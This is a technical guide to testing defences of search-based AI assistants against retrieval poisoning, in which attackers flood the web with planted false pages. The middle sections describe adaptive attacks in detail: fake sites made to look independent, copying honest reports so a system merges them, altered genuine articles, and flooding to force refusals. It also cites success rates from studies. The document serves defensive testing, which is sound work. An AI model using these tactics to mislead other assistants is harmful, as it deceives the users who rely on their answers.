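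The easiest remedy is to fetch the few pages that decide the quorum directly from their operators' sites, which takes three requests for the homeowner's question. The index can still omit those pages, but it can't alter their text. The reading model needs a different check. A second model from another company helps somewhat, but a program that looks up the filter's certification number in an official database avoids language model errors entirely.

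### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. The same sum can measure concentration in retrieved pages, using each party's share of the pages. It is 1 if one party supplies every page, and it falls as more parties supply equal shares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives an effective number of parties, which Tannenbaum calculates for cited domains.

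The homeowner's ten pages come from ten domains, so each domain has a share of 0.1 and the sum of squared shares is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. By operator, M has a share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, so the sum is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. By index, the sum is 1 because all ten pages come from the same index. The table shows how these figures change with the defence, with the effective number in brackets.

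| Count by | Ten pages as retrieved | One page per operator | One page per operator, two fetched directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | 0.10 (10) | 0.20 (5) | 0.20 (5) |
| Operator | 0.40 (2.5) | 0.20 (5) | 0.20 (5) |
| Index | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.44 (2.3) |

In the last column, the system fetches the laboratory's and the utility's pages from addresses the defender stored in advance, so neither page depends on the index. The index then has a share of 0.6, and the two direct routes have 0.2 each.

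A flood looks most diverse when measured by domain count, so a defender should never report that count alone. The cap on operators raises the effective number of operators from 2.5 to 5 but does not reduce dependence on one search index.

The effective number of parties equals the effective number of sources from the correlation formula only when pages in the same group have identical errors, different groups have unrelated errors, and the system gives every page the same weight. M's pages meet the first condition, so the ten retrieved pages are worth only 2.5 independent ones if the system averages them. This is fewer than the five operators present because M supplies six of the ten pages.

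Studies of AI citations often use the Gini index instead, which is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site gets nearly all of them. It suits comparisons between products, and *Don't Measure Once* (2026) used it to find that Google's AI Mode was more concentrated than ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity. But it can mislead in an audit because an answer that cites two sites equally scores 0, the best possible result. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), for example, found that Gemini and Grok had lower Gini scores than traditional search engines even though they cited fewer sources. The sum of squared shares for two equal sites is 0.5, which reflects that there are only two.

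No study has established a safe value for any of these sums. A practical rule is to look for rows with an effective number close to 1 and decide whether that party deserves so much trust. A city's own fee schedule deserves it, even though the answer then depends on a single operator. For a disputed health claim, searching a second index is probably worth the money, since Brave charges $5 per thousand searches, or half a cent for the homeowner's question.

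The audit also needs repeating, because suppliers change. Microsoft closed Bing's public search interface in August 2025, so tools that relied on it had to find another source. In November 2026 the *New York Times* sued Brave for copying its pages and selling them to AI companies. If the newspaper wins and Brave has to remove those pages, every assistant that depends on Brave's index could lose them at once. A system that records the index and date with each stored answer can find and recheck the answers that such a change affects.

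## Testing the defence against an attacker who adapts

In most of the experiments described so far, attackers did not adapt their false pages to the defence. A real attacker can learn the rule from documentation, or by asking the assistant questions and seeing which pages it cites. *TriShieldRAG* repeats a standard warning that a defence tested only against older attacks "establishes nothing". One layer of its own defence looked for pages that repeat the user's question word for word, and an attacker evaded it by leaving the question out.

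Sung and colleagues found a similar result with a filter that rejects pages containing nearly all the words of a question. It stopped every planted page that copied the question in full. When planted pages contained only four of the question's words, one still reached the top ten for 78% of the questions in one collection. In the other collection, the filter halved the quality of the ranking on ordinary questions.

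### Questions and invented subjects

A tester can start with three groups of questions, sorted by the number of honest operators who address the claim: ten or more, two to five, and none. Each group needs at least 100 questions. If an attack fails on all 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of a 95% interval). With 300 questions, that limit falls to 1.3%. Questions about one product share the same pages, so the calculation should treat each product as one case.

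The test should use invented products, and invented laboratories and magazines that write about them, so that false claims harm nobody and the model can't know the answers from its training. The tester writes a fixed record of facts for each product, then honest pages that report them. About half of the claims should be true, because a test made only of false claims would give a perfect score to a system that rejects everything. Metales and colleagues found that models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

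Some of the honest pages should, like real ones, reprint a single agency story, some should share an owner, and a few should come from new sites with no history. Without such pages, the test can't measure how often the system merges or excludes honest sources. The tester also supplies registration dates, server addresses and ownership statements for every invented site, because the grouping software needs them. The tester hides the true list of operators from the team that built the defence.

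These tests should run on a private copy of the index. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, attacked AI systems that search the news to forecast events such as share price moves. They used frozen archives because a live test would have meant publishing fake financial news. They also searched the web for any real report of each invented event, and one of them read every planted article before the test. Automation can save some of this work. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, automatically generated 300 harmless test cases and ran them on 17 models.

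### Runs and controls

The tester should vary the number of planted pages (say 1, 3, 10 and 30) separately from the number of operators they appear to have (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10). *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of pages against forecasters built on small open models. One false article moved 56% of the forecasts it contradicted to the attacker's side, and ten moved 89%. These results can't show what a rule about operators would add.

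Testing with a single planted page can make a defence look much better than it is. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the scores of five retrieved passages. With one planted passage, the two best detectors each caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96 such answers.

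The system answers every question four times, once for each combination of attack (present or absent) and defence (on or off). Dahal and Xiong used this design because it separates the wrong answers that a defence prevents from those it causes. The tester should save the retrieved pages and the full answers so that an assessor can score them again.

The attacked runs come in two versions. In one, the tester puts the planted pages straight into the retrieved set, which measures how the rule and the model handle them. In the other, the system searches for itself, so the planted pages must also rank high enough to be retrieved. In the tests by Zhang and Stadie, a system that searched once retrieved the planted article 17% of the time. Two systems modelled on leading commercial forecasters, in which many agents search separately, retrieved it in 88% and 90% of runs.

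Zhang and Stadie used two controls to measure how much of the change came from the attack. One was to repeat a run with no planted article, because language models can give different answers to the same question, and 17% of the relevant forecasts reversed. The other was to replace the fabricated article with a real one. The real article changed 22% of decisions and the fabricated one 64%, so about a third of the apparent effect came from adding any new document.

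### Attackers who know the rule

*TRIS* (2026), which describes a three-layer defence, sorts attackers by what they know. Level 0 attackers are unaware of the defence, level 1 attackers know its design but not its settings, level 2 attackers also know the model that compares passages, and level 3 attackers know everything, including the thresholds. *TRIS* reports tests only at levels 0 and 1. A builder can test level 3 with fairly little effort by giving a colleague the code, asking them to attack the system, and showing them after each attempt which of their sites it linked.

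An adaptive attack may fail because it is weak, so the tester should first try it with the defence off. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* did this and, as a further control, tested an attack designed to evade a layer that was switched off. With only the last layer of the defence on, an ordinary attack got 5 of 213 answers past it, an attack designed to evade that layer got 17, and the control attack got 18. The improvement therefore did not come from evading the last layer.

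The table lists the responses that a tester should expect from an attacker who faces an operator rule.

| Response | What it looks like in the results |
| --- | --- |
| Pages that look unrelated | Success stays near zero, then jumps when the number of apparent operators reaches the quorum |
| Reputable sites that the attacker buys or breaks into | Success with very few operators, all of them on the "separate" list |
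| Posts on trusted platforms | Many exposed questions, but the log credits the false claim to the platform or to an honest author |
| Flooding that aims at refusal | Low attack success, with many more refusals than in the run without the attack |
| Copying honest pages so that the system merges them | The count of honest operators falls when the attack begins |

The attacker can make pages look unrelated by presenting the same false claim from different angles. Zhang and Stadie tried eight paraphrases of one article and found that the system retrieved at least one of them for 28% of questions, compared with 21% for a single article. Four articles that covered the event from earnings, sector, price and economic angles raised the rate from 25% to 59%. The attacker will also give each site its own host and registration, much as KAX17's operator did not declare that its Tor relays were related.

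Lu and Zhang tested a list of approved publishers, the 2,000 most common in their archive. With the list in place, five false articles reversed 14% of forecasts, about the level of chance, down from 74% without it. When they relabelled the same articles with the names of approved publishers, the share rose to 77%. Checking domains would stop false labels, but it would still let through articles from an approved domain that had changed hands. An attacker could also use a paid press-release service, where any customer can publish. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake 2021 release about Walmart that raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before Walmart denied it.

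Attackers can also take a genuine article and change one fact. A filter that used a model to judge whether each passage was fabricated removed 99.7% of the invented articles but only 35% of the altered ones. Without the filter, the altered articles were less persuasive, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts compared with 74% for the invented ones.

A model may still answer when the pages it retrieves contradict each other. When Zhang and Stadie planted two articles that argued opposite directions, the models made confident forecasts, and the direction depended on which article they gave more weight. But if a quorum rule makes the system decline whenever both sides have enough sources, anyone who can reach the quorum can block the right answer.

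An attacker can exploit some grouping software by copying honest reports. The entity-novelty test, for example, treats a report with few new names and figures as a copy. Suppose M publishes one page that repeats the names and figures from all four honest reports on the water filter, and dates it earlier than any of them. The test would then treat the honest reports as copies of M's page, and a system that keeps only the earliest report in each group would keep M's. No experiment has confirmed this, but a tester can check it in an afternoon.

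### What to measure

A question counts as exposed if at least one planted page reaches the model.

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Overall attack success | Share of all attacked questions that get the attacker's answer |
| Success among exposed questions | The same share, counting only exposed questions |
| Clean accuracy | Share of questions that the system answers correctly with no attack |
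| Refusals | Share that the system declines, with and without the attack |
| Other wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong but not the attacker's |
| Operators needed for 50% success | The fewest operators, built to look separate, that bring overall success to 50% |

The two success rates can change by different amounts. When Li and colleagues required the planted passages to get through the first keyword search as well, overall success against the undefended system fell from about 55% to 39%, but success among exposed questions fell only from 58% to 51%. Most of the overall drop came from the search, and the model was nearly as easy to fool once the passages reached it. An attacker who learns to rank better would therefore undo most of the drop.

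The last measure in the table counts operators rather than pages because extra pages cost almost nothing. The tester should count the operators the attacker built, regardless of how many the system recognised. If M builds five separate-looking sites and the system links three of them as one operator, the system counts three operators although M has paid for five.

The attack success rate also leaves out refusals and other wrong answers. Lee and Kim compared the answers to each question in the clean run and under attack. Of the questions Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly in the clean run, it gave the attacker's answer to 26% under attack, declined to answer 31%, and gave some other wrong answer to 12%.

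A defence can also cause attacks to succeed. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then settles conflicts using the model's own knowledge. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others, leaving 60 that contained it. A program counted these by searching each response for the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, they found that 16 of the 20 improvements were real, but only 6 of the 20 new failures were. The other 14 apparent failures mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it.

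A second model, which judged whether each response endorsed the claim, counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. The judge was often unsure and matched human readers on only 64 of 95 responses, so people should read a sample. It also could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary questions on the same collection were correct, so the defence's effect on useful answers is still unclear. Dahal and Xiong also told the answering model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. This raised endorsements from 35 to 61, so testers should measure the effect of even a harmless-looking warning.

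An attack may not show up in average accuracy when nobody yet knows the right answer. The forecasters Zhang and Stadie tested were right 48% of the time before the attack and 52% under it, a difference that could be chance. But they had largely adopted the attacker's guesses, so their accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when those guesses turned out wrong and rose from 46% to 86% when they turned out right.

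### FloodRAG, a test on live products

A private index can't reproduce the ranking and spam filters of a commercial search engine. *FloodRAG* is a project to measure how many false pages it takes to mislead real products, including ChatGPT Search, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot. It is still being built and has published no results.

The researcher invents tennis players because their careers consist of checkable facts and using fictional people avoids damaging anyone's reputation. Each player gets a website, a statistics entry, a few articles on separate domains, and a discussion thread on a site the researcher controls. The test has four phases.

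1. A pilot with two or three players measures how long search engines take to index the pages.
2. The researcher publishes different amounts of honest material and records when the products start to know each player. A comparison with real, little-known players checks whether the products treat the invented ones similarly.
3. The researcher adds 1, 3, 10, 30 or more false pages about some players and none about others. The players without false pages show how much the answers drift anyway.
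4. The researcher removes the false pages and measures how long the products keep repeating the claims.

The main result will be the dose-to-flip, or D50, the smallest number of false pages at which a product states the falsehood at least half the time. Dividing D50 by the number of honest pages about the player gives a relative dose that can be compared across subjects. If D50 is ten and there are five honest pages, the relative dose is 2. The false claims will include both a wrong career-high ranking and an invented ban, because a model may be less likely to repeat a damaging claim.

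The Ahrefs experiment with an invented luxury brand, described in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025), suggests that the number of planted pages could be low. It used only three planted stories, which is too few to show how the effect grows with the number of pages.

FloodRAG varies the number of false pages, so to test a diversity rule, a tester would have to publish the same number of pages under one apparent operator for some players and under several for others. A live test puts false text on the web that other systems may collect, even if its subjects are invented. The project plans to mark its pages as fabricated, remove them promptly and tell the companies before publishing. A builder should use a live test only as a last check on a system that has already passed private tests.

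### A worked comparison

The results in this table are illustrative. They come from applying three rules to an invented test, and no real system produced them. Of the test's 100 questions, 40 have ten honest operators each, 20 have four, 20 have two and 20 have none. Each honest operator has one page, the system reads ten pages, and the attacker's pages always rank first.

With no rule, the system gives whichever answer has more pages, and declines to answer if there is a tie or no relevant page. The domain cap does the same after admitting one page per domain. Under the operator quorum, the system admits one page per operator and answers only if exactly one side has at least three operators. Each cell shows the number of correct answers, answers the attacker wanted, and refusals.

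| Attack | No rule | Domain cap | Operator quorum of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 / 0 / 20 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 60 / 0 / 40 |
| Ten pages on one domain | 0 / 100 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 40 |
| Ten domains that the system links to one operator | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 40 |
| Ten domains that look like three operators | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 40 / 60 |
| Ten domains that look like eight operators | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
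| Operators needed for 50% success | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Operators needed to halve the right answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The domain cap stops only an attacker who uses few domains. With the quorum, one operator can no longer win any question, but the system gives 20 fewer right answers when nobody is attacking, because it declines the questions with two honest operators.

An attacker with three apparent operators can prevent every right answer under the quorum, even though attack success is only 40%. On the questions with four or ten honest operators, both sides reach the quorum and the system declines to answer. If each operator costs the attacker $300, as in the earlier example, getting a false answer on most questions costs $2,400, while causing refusals costs $900. A seller who is content for the assistant to say nothing about a rival's product would pay the smaller amount.

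If the system read 20 pages instead of 10, an attacker would need 18 operators instead of 8 to succeed 50% of the time, because there would be more honest pages to crowd out. Causing refusals would still take three operators. To address refusals, the system could search again when both sides reach the quorum, or count only operators that it has positive reason to consider separate.

### Deciding whether the defence passes

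The tester should write down the pass marks before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. No experiment has established the right values, so the ones below are only reasonable starting points.

1. When one operator runs all the planted pages, attack success stays within the variation between repeated runs, however many pages there are. The upper end of its 95% interval is below 5%.
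2. The number of operators needed for 50% success, multiplied by the cost of each, is more than an attacker could gain from the question.
3. On ordinary questions with enough honest operators for the quorum, accuracy falls by no more than three points and refusals rise by no more than five.
4. An attacker with too few operators to reach the quorum raises refusals by no more than five points.
5. The system wrongly merges no more than 2% of pairs of separate honest operators, including when an attacker copies their pages.
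6. When no honest operator has covered the subject, the system declines or attributes the claim to its source.
7. Every adaptive attack in the test works when the defence is off.

These marks apply to each group of questions separately, since a good result on well-covered subjects can hide a bad one on obscure ones.

The strongest defence that Zhang and Stadie tested split the archive into eight parts, had a model remove suspicious passages from each, made eight separate forecasts and took the median. Four planted articles reversed no more forecasts than chance would. Sixteen altered copies of a real article raised the share of forecasts reversed from 7% to 18%. That counted as beating the defence under a rule the researchers had set beforehand, although the test had only 42 questions.

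With no attack, the same defence changed 29% of decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 9%. The defence discarded 39% of the genuine passages, and each forecast took 48 model calls. Like CoordGuard, which lost accuracy on ordinary questions in exchange for protection, it would probably fail the third criterion.

### What to watch after launch

A system that passed testing can get worse without an attack, for instance when its search supplier changes. Li and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds after any change to the search method, the index, the number of retrieved pages or the model that compares passages. They also recommend monitoring how often the defence removes pages and how many it removes each time.

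The expected trigger rate can come from honest traffic. In tests, Li and colleagues used 500 honest searches to choose a threshold meant to trigger on 10% of such searches. It triggered on 9.6% of other honest searches and 51% of attacked ones. If the live rate on a single topic rises well above the expected rate, someone should read the pages.

Several other changes deserve an alert:

- Refusals rise on one subject while the number of honest pages about it stays the same.
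- Many answers pass with exactly the minimum number of operators, and one of those operators appeared recently.
- A group of linked sites suddenly absorbs established publishers, which may mean that someone is copying their pages.
- A site with a long record changes its owner or server, or starts covering a new subject.
- Several unrelated accounts on one platform begin to make the same claim.

The operator should also keep part of the invented test set private and run it every week against a copy of the live system, adding new attacks as they appear. Honest publishers need a way to report that the system has wrongly grouped them with another publisher, because a small laboratory may notice the mistake long before the monitoring detects it. Some complaints will come from attackers, as happened on Tor's mailing list, so the operator should check the evidence before removing a publisher from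 a group.
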